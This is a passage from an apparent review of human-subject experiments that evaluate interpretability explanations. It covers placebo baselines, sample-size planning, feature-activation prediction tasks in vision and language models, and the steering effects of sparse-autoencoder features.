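Comparing people who saw an explanation with people who saw nothing does not show whether the explanation's content helped. Any diagram might make people pay more attention, which is why Colin and colleagues included the uninformative heatmap. A diagram might also make people trust the model more. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when they saw placebo explanations than when they saw none. People who agree with a model more will probably also predict more often that it is right, which raises their scores on every item where it is. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a baseline without explanations and, for comparative studies, another with random explanations.

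A large experiment shows how much a placebo can change the interpretation of a result. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested 796 people on Mechanical Turk. In each of ten trials, participants saw two models' price predictions for the same Airbnb listing, each with its error and a bar chart of the features supposedly important to the model. They had to choose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers evaluated both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

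Some charts came from SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its features. Others showed the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, two simple models that many researchers consider interpretable in themselves. The placebo charts looked the same but contained random numbers. Half of the conditions used 19 numerical features, and the other half used eight more, most of them categories such as room type. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

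| Chart | Both | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6 | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Random (placebo) | 54.8 | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Lasso | 54.2 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Ridge | 50.9 | 55.1 | 46.7 |

With 27 features, people who saw SHAP charts chose correctly 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for people who saw random numbers as a placebo. SHAP's advantage was 9.3 points over the placebo and 19.5 points over guessing. Ridge and lasso did worse than the placebo.

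Dinu and colleagues suggest that people scored 60 per cent with meaningless charts by choosing the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against relying on it. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten trials with 27 features and in five of the ten with 19, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' scores. The researchers present this explanation as a guess that needs its own experiment. The study had no group without charts, so it cannot show whether random charts help or harm compared with no charts. Participants also judged which model was better and did not predict any outputs, so their scores don't carry over to simulatability, although the lesson about baselines does.

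An experimenter can calculate what such rules would score before recruiting anyone. For a prediction test, the obvious rules are to give the true answer, to say that nothing will change, and to repeat the model's previous answer. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers used the last rule when a follow-up question was nearly a paraphrase of the original. They assumed GPT-4 would answer the same way, and they were often right without any explanation. People with a circuit explanation should at least beat the best of these rules.

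A natural placebo for an attribution graph is the same graph with its labels shuffled. In the Kyoto example, the node fed by the word "Kyoto" would then carry the label "a currency comes next". The shuffled graph would be as large and look as technical as the original. An experimenter could also keep the labels and rewire the edges, or show the labels in a plain list. Comparing people's performance across these versions shows which parts of the explanation produce the gain. If people do as well with the list as with the graph, the gain came from the feature names rather than the circuit.

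Shuffling has two drawbacks. First, participants may notice that a label makes no sense where it stands, and a placebo no longer controls for expectations once people recognise it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) suggests measuring expectations and adjusting for them statistically in such cases. Swapping labels only between nodes of similar type would make the shuffling harder to spot. Second, a shuffled graph contains false information, so people who believe it may do worse than people who saw no graph. If accuracy is 60 per cent without a graph, 54 per cent with a shuffled one and 62 per cent with the real one, the real graph beats the placebo by 8 points but beats having no graph by only 2. A study needs both comparison groups to separate the benefit of the real graph from the harm done by the shuffled one.

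Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked two language models to judge how far off a household energy forecast would be. The models' accuracy was 41.7 per cent with the numerical data alone and 39.2 per cent with a well-written explanation added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate experiment with a placebo text showed that adding text made the models more confident, regardless of its content.

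### Misread graphs and wrong graphs

To tell whether a person misread the graph or the graph itself is wrong, an experimenter needs to know both what the graph implies for each item and what the model did. The graph's implications can be computed with a *mechanical reader*, a program that applies the graph literally. For each item, the program changes the activation named in the question, adds up the edges again and reports the resulting answer. It has no world knowledge and makes no mistakes in applying the graph, so its score is the accuracy of the graph itself.

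A mechanical reader of the Kyoto graph can calculate which feature's ablation would lower the score of "yen" more. The score would be 3 without "places in Japan" and 2 without "a currency comes next", so it chooses the latter. It cannot determine whether "yen" would still be the model's answer, because the graph contains no scores for other words. People will answer that question anyway, by drawing on something other than the graph. The mechanical reader therefore also shows which items belong in the test, namely those that can be answered from the graph.

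Suppose that every item has two options, that the graph implies the right one on 80 per cent of items, and that people give the answer it implies on 85 per cent. If misreadings are as common on the items where the graph is right as on those where it is wrong, 100 answers divide as follows:

| | Person follows the graph | Person departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph is right | 68 correct | 12 wrong |
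| Graph is wrong | 17 wrong | 3 correct |

The graph is right 80 per cent of the time and people read it correctly 85 per cent of the time, so with two options they score 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71 per cent. Of their 29 errors per 100 answers, 12 come from misreading a correct graph and 17 from following a wrong one. Perfect reading would raise the score to 80 per cent, while a perfect graph would raise it to 85, so the researchers should improve the graph before redesigning the diagram. With four options, a person who misreads a wrong graph may choose another wrong answer. If those misreadings are random, the score drops to 69 per cent.

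The assumption about misreadings matters a great deal because people may depart from a graph where it looks implausible. If they reject it on half of the items where it is wrong, but follow it on 85 per cent of items overall, they score 85 per cent and beat the mechanical reader. The gain comes from outside knowledge, which the group without explanations also has. An experimenter should therefore count the four kinds of answer directly rather than infer them from the total.

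The mechanical reader has to be an ordinary program, because a language model told to follow the graph might use its own knowledge instead. Poché and colleagues warn that language models in this role can bypass explanations. The program can also check whether a shuffled graph works as a placebo. If the program scores well above chance with the shuffled graph, the shuffling has left some real information in place.

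### How many people a test needs

The number of answers required in each group depends on the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, that the experimenter wants to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For 68 against 60 per cent, the formula gives 561 answers per group, and a refinement common in statistical software gives about 563.

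These answers would have to be independent, but answers from one person are correlated, because someone who has misunderstood the diagram will get many items wrong. The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them. With 18 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.85, so each group needs about 1,042 answers, or 58 people. A study with three groups, given a real graph, a placebo or no graph, needs 174 people.

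Both assumptions could be wrong. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the required number to 138 people per group, so a pilot study to estimate the correlation is worthwhile. A true gain of 4 points instead of 8 would raise the required number to nearly 240. Most published studies have been smaller. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, each group had about 30 people, who gave 21 answers each. If their answers also had a correlation of 0.05, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The result for the foxes therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit from any single heatmap method, although a general benefit is unlikely because none of the six methods scored above 1.00.

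Recruiting more people does not make up for having too few items. Dinu and colleagues found that differences between items accounted for much of the variation in their results, more than differences between people. Hase and Bansal allowed for variation between items by resampling both items and participants when they calculated their margins of error. If 58 people per group all answer the same 18 questions about one graph, the study can estimate the gain for those questions quite precisely, but it has tested only one graph. To find out whether attribution graphs generally help people, an experimenter would have to ask about many graphs.

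## Predicting which inputs activate a feature

A reader who misjudges what a feature responds to will misread every edge connected to it in an attribution graph. Researchers can test this part of an explanation separately by showing people examples or a label for one feature and asking which new inputs will activate it. Most such experiments have explained the feature with a set of images and no written label.

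### The two-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task that later studies adapted. They took their units from Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose layers consist of channels. Each channel responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in an image, and its average response over the image served as the unit's activation. A trial went like this:

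1. Before the experiment, the researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit.
2. The participant saw nine reference photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other.
3. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant picked the one they expected to activate the unit strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
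5. The screen then showed the right answer.

If the top nine images include a zebra, a striped shirt and a picket fence, and the new photographs show a barcode and a bowl of soup, someone who has noticed the stripes will pick the barcode. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks, and the researchers told lay participants that they were looking for the "favorite images" of a computer program.

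In another version of the task, the reference images were synthetic. A program made each one by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Researchers had relied heavily on such images, called feature visualisations, to study what vision models respond to. Borowski and colleagues included natural photographs only as a simple baseline.

Natural reference images, the baseline, helped people more than synthetic ones. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with this type of network judged 45 units. They were right 92 per cent of the time with natural images, 82 per cent with synthetic images and close to 50 per cent, or chance, with no images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images than with synthetic ones. The synthetic images typically activated the units about ten times as strongly as the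 natural ones, so stronger activation did not make an image more informative.

An explanation gain of around 40 points is much larger than the 8 points that participants gained from saliency maps in the study by Yang and colleagues. One reason is that people have no expectations about an unknown unit before they see the references, whereas they can guess a classifier's answer from the photograph alone. Predicting which inputs activate a unit is also a much narrower task than predicting a classifier's answer.

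A second experiment, with 80 units, compared ten experts with 13 lay people and varied the number of reference images. Some trials had a single strongly activating image, and others had nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones:

| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |

Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44). With 23 participants, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but the result gave later researchers some reason to recruit participants cheaply online. In the first experiment, units the researchers had picked for clarity were only slightly easier for participants than randomly chosen ones.

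Borowski and colleagues made every design choice in the participants' favour and describe their figures as an approximate upper bound. Correct answers often surprised them because they could not see how participants had reached them. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, which may help explain how they did it.

### Larger models are no easier

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether bigger networks have clearer units. They might, because a network with more units has less need to make one unit respond to several things. The study used nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. On Mechanical Turk, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses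 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

With natural reference images, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every model. None was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. Accuracy was slightly lower for the newest designs, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit from scale than against a small one. Natural images again helped more than synthetic ones in every model tested with both.

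People's accuracy varied far more between units within one model than between models. An average of 80 per cent can include some units that nearly everyone understands and others on which people do little better than guessing.

### Passing the test by elimination

Two later studies led by Julien Colin found that people can often succeed without knowing what the unit responds to. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to fish scales. The images that activate it strongly will mostly show fish, and those that activate it weakly might show dogs. If the two new photographs also show a fish and a dog, a participant can match fish with fish without thinking about scales.

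Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people do by elimination alone. They reused trials from Zimmermann and colleagues' study but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which contain almost no information about the unit. They kept the weakly activating references, so participants could still work out what the unit did not respond to.

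If elimination hadn't helped, accuracy would have been 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network (62 participants), and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants). Both results were clearly above chance.

The new baselines change how the models compare. Zimmermann and colleagues found accuracies of about 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. A gap of 3 points between scores from different groups of people is too small to prove that ViT-B/32 is the clearer model. But the experiment shows that 50 per cent is the wrong baseline for this task, and that the baseline has to be measured separately for each model.

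### Single neurons and learned features

Borowski and Zimmermann's teams tested individual units, whereas attribution graphs consist of learned features. Colin and colleagues compared the two directly in experiments that they first published in 2024 and revised in 2026. They obtained their features by *dictionary learning*, a family of methods that looks for a set of directions from which a layer's activations can be rebuilt. Their version, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables:

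A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each row of A holds a layer's activations for one image. Each column of D is a direction, and the entries of Z measure how much of each direction an image contains. No entry may be negative, so directions can add together but not cancel out, which tends to keep each one simple.

To pair each neuron in the test with a feature, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. If the neuron responds to both fish scales and brick walls, the feature would ideally respond to only one of them. The researchers checked that the features influenced the classifier's decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

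The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392. Each person judged only neurons or only features. In two of the three experiments, the researchers also tried to block the fish-and-dog shortcut by choosing weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from the nearest broader category.

| Network | Shortcut | Features | Neurons | Difference |
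|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Open | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | Partly blocked | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | Partly blocked | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

Features were easier than neurons in all three experiments, and for ResNet-50 the advantage was larger with the shortcut partly blocked. The researchers looked through the trials by hand and judged that the block was only partial. Accuracy on features also rose with layer depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38, while accuracy on neurons showed no reliable trend.

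This is decent evidence for building explanations from learned features. It is better than the earlier evidence for language models, where, as Colin and colleagues note, a single author had rated 162 neurons and features. But the advantage is modest and comes from two convolutional vision networks. The method also learned ten directions around one neuron at a time, while language-model researchers usually learn many thousands of features from a whole layer at once. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a few active features.

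*Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses sparse autoencoders and covers six vision transformers. To keep participants from answering by elimination, the researchers replaced the two-choice question with a task in which people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. The explanation consisted of nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in each, and a synthetic image.

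The score depends on p, the share of the image's pixels that are less active than the clicked one, and on m, the share that are less active than the image's average:

score = 0.5 × p ÷ m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

If 70 per cent of the pixels have below-average activation and a person clicks on one that is more active than 85 per cent of all the pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activation, and random clicks in this example would average only 0.40. People don't click at random, though. They may well choose the most prominent object, which could often be right, so a group that clicked without seeing any explanation would be a better baseline.

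Across this task and a companion description task, 377 participants gave usable answers. Median clicking scores ranged from 71 out of 100 for features from DINOv2 to 86 for features from ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled images. Scores were lower for all four general-purpose models in the study than for ViT-B, which was about the same size. People found features easier to locate in models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (a rank correlation of 0.91, though from only six models). Features learned with a sparse autoencoder are therefore not equally clear in every network.

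### Finding the odd text out

Experiments in which people, not models, predict the activations of language-model features appear to be rare. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report one in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They adapted the intruder task, which researchers introduced in 2009 to test whether topic models' word lists made sense to people.

Each question had five excerpts of 32 word-pieces. Four activated the feature, with the activating words highlighted. The fifth was the intruder, which activated other features but not this one, and had random words highlighted. For the feature "places in Japan", the highlighted words might be "Osaka", "Nara", "Hokkaido", "Kyoto" and "ladder". A person guessing at random would find the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

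The researchers divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and drew all four activating excerpts from one group, so their activations were similar. The raters did not know which group it was. The test covered more of the activation range than the vision experiments, in which the strongly activating images came only from the top.

The human raters found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, averaged over 56 features, and 78 per cent of the time when the excerpts came from the groups with the strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. These figures are not directly comparable with the vision results because guessing succeeds less often here. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the raters scored 56 per cent overall and about 73 per cent on the groups with the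 strongest activations, compared with 84 per cent for Borowski and colleagues' experts with natural images.

The raters, Paulo and Belrose, had a stake in the method and know far more about such features than most readers of an attribution graph. On a smaller set of 40 features, their scores had a correlation of 0.87, so the results don't depend on one person's judgment. Each feature had only 10 to 20 questions spread over ten groups, which is too few to show how any single feature behaves at a particular strength. The features came from SmolLM2, a small language model by current standards, with 135 million parameters.

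Paulo and Belrose also deliberately showed the raters no labels, because they think people can grasp a feature intuitively even if nobody can describe it in a few words. Their experiment therefore shows that many features have examples with something recognisable in common, but not that the label in a graph captures it. To test that, an experimenter would give people only the label and ask which of two excerpts activates the feature, a task researchers usually give to language models.

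A test of labels would need to compare people's accuracy with their accuracy on meaningless features, as well as with guessing. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. If people can predict which inputs activate such features nearly as well as they can for properly trained ones, high accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

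### When only the strongest activations count

In Borowski and colleagues' experiments with nine references of each kind, the correct photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000. Their 92 per cent accuracy therefore measures how well people distinguish images in the top 0.25 per cent from images at the very bottom.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment on two models, using less extreme photographs but the same references. In the mildest version, the correct photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

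The harder test would be unfair if the strongest activations formed a separate cluster with a different cause from the rest. The researchers looked for such a cluster and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. That makes a sudden change in the kind of image that activates a unit less likely, but the kind of image could still change gradually as the activation falls.

Accuracy fell less steeply for the language-model features. In Paulo and Belrose's study, it was up to 20 per cent higher with the strongest activations than with the weakest, where it was still well above chance. But the reference examples became weaker along with the test items, so the raters always saw examples of the relevant strength. Someone with only a label usually has a description of the strongest examples and has to apply it to everything else.

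An invented example shows how much this can overstate a label's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 excerpts in a collection activate a feature labeled "places in Japan". Nearly all of the excerpts that activate it most strongly name a place in Japan, but many of the others name cities elsewhere in East Asia or are about travel in general. In each question, a person sees one excerpt that activates the feature and one that neither activates it nor fits the label. They choose the excerpt that fits the label, or guess if neither does.

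| Activation | Excerpts | Excerpts that fit the label | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 95 | 97.5% |
| Middling | 300 | 120 | 70% |
| Weak | 600 | 60 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 275 | 64% |

The person recognises 95 of the strong excerpts and guesses half of the other five correctly, for a score of 97.5 per cent. An experimenter who tested only strong excerpts would conclude that the label was almost perfect, although it fits just over a quarter of the excerpts that activate the feature.

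Weak activations matter less than strong ones because they produce weaker edges, but they can still affect the output. If the average activations in the three groups are 9, 5 and 1, the label accounts for about half of the total activation, which is better than a quarter. But the middle group contributes as much to the total as the other two combined, and the label misses most of it. A reader of the Kyoto graph would expect the feature to be inactive on "In Seoul, people pay in". If its activation there is 2, the edge with weight 0.5 adds 1 to the score of "yen", which the reader would not predict.

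Experimenters can avoid the problem by drawing test items from the whole range of activations and reporting accuracy separately for each part of it. They should also include near misses, which are inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. For example, Ameisen and colleagues first took a 6-plus-9 feature for "any sum ending in 5". A person with that wrong label who was asked whether 36 + 59 or 32 + 44 activates the feature would still answer correctly, because only the first sum ends in 5. If the second sum were 32 + 43, that person would have to guess, because both sums would end in 5.

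## Predicting the effect of an intervention

A person who knows which inputs activate a feature can still mispredict the effect of an intervention. The best evidence on how well people predict such effects comes from experiments with vision models in which researchers covered part of an image.

### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that anyone who understands why a unit responds to an image should be able to predict how its activation changes when a patch hides part of that image. They wanted to test the common belief that synthetic feature visualisations isolate the feature that causes a unit to activate. Photographs may not isolate it, because features often appear together. For example, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with a dog's face, so a set of dog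 photographs may not show which of the two activates the unit.

The instructions explained the task with an easy example. Participants saw reference images containing bird-like shapes, and two copies of a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water. A plain square covered the bird in one copy and the dog in the other. The right answer was the copy where the bird was still visible.

For the real questions, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and tried the square, which covered about 16 per cent of the image, at every possible position. They kept the copies with the lowest and highest activation, and participants chose the one they expected to activate the unit more.

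The 18 units came from nine layers of Inception V1, and Borowski and colleagues had already used them in their activation task. Of the 323 crowd workers in the project, 250 supplied the main results, 50 for each of five conditions:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs that strongly activated the unit
- five such photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
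- no reference images

Each worker answered one question per unit, plus three very easy ones that served as attention checks. Workers with reference images first had to answer a block of four practice questions without a mistake. Two of the researchers also answered all the questions, to show what motivated experts could achieve.

Accuracy was 60 per cent without reference images and 67 per cent with synthetic images (68 per cent in the paper's abstract). The other three kinds of reference image gave 66 to 67 per cent, so the explanation gain was about 7 points for every kind. All four gains were statistically significant, but the differences between kinds were not. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the study could have missed a small advantage for one kind.

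These scores are far below the 82 and 92 per cent from Borowski and colleagues' activation task. A likely reason is that both options now show the same scene. A general impression of the unit is enough to choose between a fish and a dog, but not between a fish with its fin hidden and the same fish with its tail hidden. The use of crowd workers doesn't explain the drop. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the activation task online, photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and on the new task the two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd.

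People scored above 50 per cent without any references because the patch that matters usually lies on something prominent. The researchers calculated the scores of a few simple rules that use no knowledge of the unit. Choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible scored 63 per cent, as did choosing the copy in which the square hid the plainer area. People with reference images scored only about 4 points higher.

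Even that lead depends on how one scores the rule about objects. Three of the researchers had marked the main object in each photograph, and the 63 per cent is the average of their separate scores. In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues report that a majority vote of the three would have scored 70 per cent, more than any group of crowd workers achieved. A score of 67 per cent on this task is therefore poor evidence that someone understands the unit, although participants may not have relied on such a rule, and they did improve when they saw references.

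Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image. For most units, it was close to chance or a little above. A few units were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together. People did clearly worse than chance on one unit, so they must have shared a wrong idea about it. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Experimenters should therefore report how large the effects in their items were, since a wrong answer matters less when the two outcomes are nearly the same.

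Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size can't neatly cover the part of an image that drives a unit. They tested only a few units of one network, and they offered two ready-made interventions rather than letting people devise their own. They did rule out the possibility that the squares made the images so strange that the network's responses no longer meant much. For 97.8 per cent of the images, the network's five most likely labels with and without the square overlapped.

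### Clearer pictures and easier units

The gain might be small because synthetic images made for newer, deeper networks tend to be noisy and hard to read. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO to make these images clearer. Any image can be described as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The older method adjusts both the strength and the position of the waves. MACO fixes their strengths at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only their positions, which keeps fine-grained noise out of the image.

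The researchers then ran a version of the occlusion task with 191 people. They dropped 17 who had scored significantly below chance and analysed the other 174. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 units in each of three networks. One group saw the older kind of synthetic image, a control group saw none, and two groups saw MACO images, one of them with a mask that faded out the less important regions.

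In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had done. Even the control group was right 83 per cent of the time. Without that group, a score of 83 per cent would have looked excellent. The answer was often obvious because the square that left the activation high had landed on the background. The main study put that square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

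The paper's statistical analysis gives the effects as changes in the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The last column of the table translates them for an imaginary person who would be right 60 per cent of the time without help:

| Reference images | Odds compared with none | Accuracy of the imaginary person |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 1.3 times | 66% |
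| MACO with mask | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 2.5 times | 79% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group and the group with the older images. The group with the older images did not do significantly better than the control group. Across all groups, the vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict, and the odds of a right answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet-50 as for the vision transformer.

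This study shows that synthetic images can help by more than the 7 points found in the 2021 experiment, if they are clear enough. It doesn't show that they help more than photographs, because no group saw photographs. The older synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs.

The units were also easier to understand because they came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". A participant who recognised broccoli in the reference images only had to choose the copy that showed more broccoli. Circuits consist largely of features from the middle of a network, which often don't correspond to anything so easy to name.

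In both studies, the intervention changed the input, as replacing "Kyoto" with "Toronto" would, and people answered a question about one unit's activation. They can do that if they know what activates the unit. To predict what happens to "yen" when a researcher ablates the "places in Japan" feature, they also need to know how that feature affects the rest of the network, which neither study tested.

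### From occlusion to ablation and steering

No published experiment appears to have asked people to predict the effect of ablating or steering an internal component. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) presents a protocol for testing people on learned features, but it asks them where in a new image a feature will activate.

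Researchers test whether feature labels fit the effects of interventions, but without human participants. A survey of this work, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), describes such tests as the most rigorous kind. An evaluator might artificially activate a feature and check whether the words implied by its description become more likely. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), the language model GPT-5.1 compared steered with unsteered text and rated from 1 to 5 whether the steering had changed how closely the text related to the feature's expected concept. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as success. GPT-5.1 saw the text after the steering had happened, so it did not have to predict the effect.

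If someone ran the experiment with people, ordinary feature labels would probably not help them much, because the labels describe what activates a feature, not what the feature does once it is active.

### What a label leaves out

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two sides of a feature separately in two versions of Gemma 2, a family of open language models. For each feature, they used the *logit lens*, a calculation that lists the words the feature would promote if it fed straight into the model's output. They then calculated two scores from the top 20 words.

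The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's top activating words that appear in this list. If the feature for "places in Japan" responded most strongly to "Osaka", "Nara", "Kyoto" and "temple", and only the first three were in the list, its input score would be 0.75.

For the *output score*, the researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then looked at the listed word that the model ranked highest as a continuation:

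P = (1 − rank of the word ÷ size of the vocabulary) × probability of the word

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any likely word. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the listed word's probability. If the probability of "Tokyo" rose from almost zero to 0.30, the score would be about 0.30.

Three of their examples, each named here after the top words in its list, show how differently features can behave:

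| Feature | Layer | Input score | Output score | Text under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school" over and over |
| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | repeated mentions of "lenses" |

Moderate steering of the first feature, which the word "primary" activates, had no meaningful effect. Strong steering made the model continue as though the previous word were "primary", so it wrote "school". Steering the "contact" feature had a similar effect, since "lenses" often follows "contact". Someone who knew that "primary" activates the first feature might instead expect steering to make the model write about primary things. None of the words that most activated the "hair" feature were in its list, so a label based on those words might not mention hair.

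Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. About 60 per cent of the features had an output score below 0.01, which means that amplifying them hardly promoted the listed words.

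A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. The list contains only words that the feature would promote directly, and a feature in an early or middle layer may work mainly by activating later features. A "places in Japan" feature could be essential to the answer "yen" without promoting any Japanese word itself. The study also covers only one family of models and steers only one feature at a time. But it shows that people can't reliably predict the result of steering from the words that activate a feature, and that the risk of a wrong prediction differs by layer. A prediction test should therefore include features from early, middle and late layers and report the results separately.

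### When the effect depends on strength

Even a label that describes a feature's effect may hold at only some of the strengths at which researchers can steer it. Researchers usually steer a labelled feature alone, at one typical strength, and accept the label if the text changes as expected. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) object to this practice and propose a grid of tests. The columns are various positive and negative strengths, and the rows are the single feature, several features together, and random directions that disturb the model by a similar amount.

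One of their features came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and had the label "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activated it most contained phrases in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five strengths:

| Strength of steering | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
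|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer at both negative and positive strengths. A person with only the label would expect fewer disclaimers at negative strengths and at least as many at positive ones. At +500, the model often replaced them with musings about its own "deep" contemplation.

That second style was only partly coherent. At +500, 12 of the 96 answers passed the researchers' check for repetitive wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text had flagged none of the answers, because it detects repeated words but not repeated phrases.

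The evidence from Gemma 2 is cleaner. When the researchers suppressed a feature with a similar label, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, as the label would suggest. But the share using a collective "we" also rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the answers passed the repetition check. A person given the label might have predicted the fall in disclaimers but could hardly have predicted the shift to "we".

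Features can also have effects together that they don't have alone. Three features in Qwen had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When the researchers suppressed any one of them at strength −500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, some of the recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients or quantities. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers steered by a similar amount in random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

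Part of this effect may come from the larger total disturbance. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed one of the three features hard enough to match the disturbance from joint suppression, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes. That rate is much lower, but the two rates' margins of error overlap slightly. In a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, strongly suppressing one feature damaged the text about as much as joint suppression did.

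Nobody knows how common such surprises are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case of a second style, which they attribute partly to the model's tendency to repeat itself at the strengths where its style changes. Their labels came from answers collected for the study, so a broader collection of texts might have produced better labels, and no human raters judged the steered text. Even so, these examples mean that a question about steering has to state the strength, and its possible answers should include the text breaking down. For questions about steering two features at once, the combined effect has to be measured, since adding up the separate effects may give the wrong answer.

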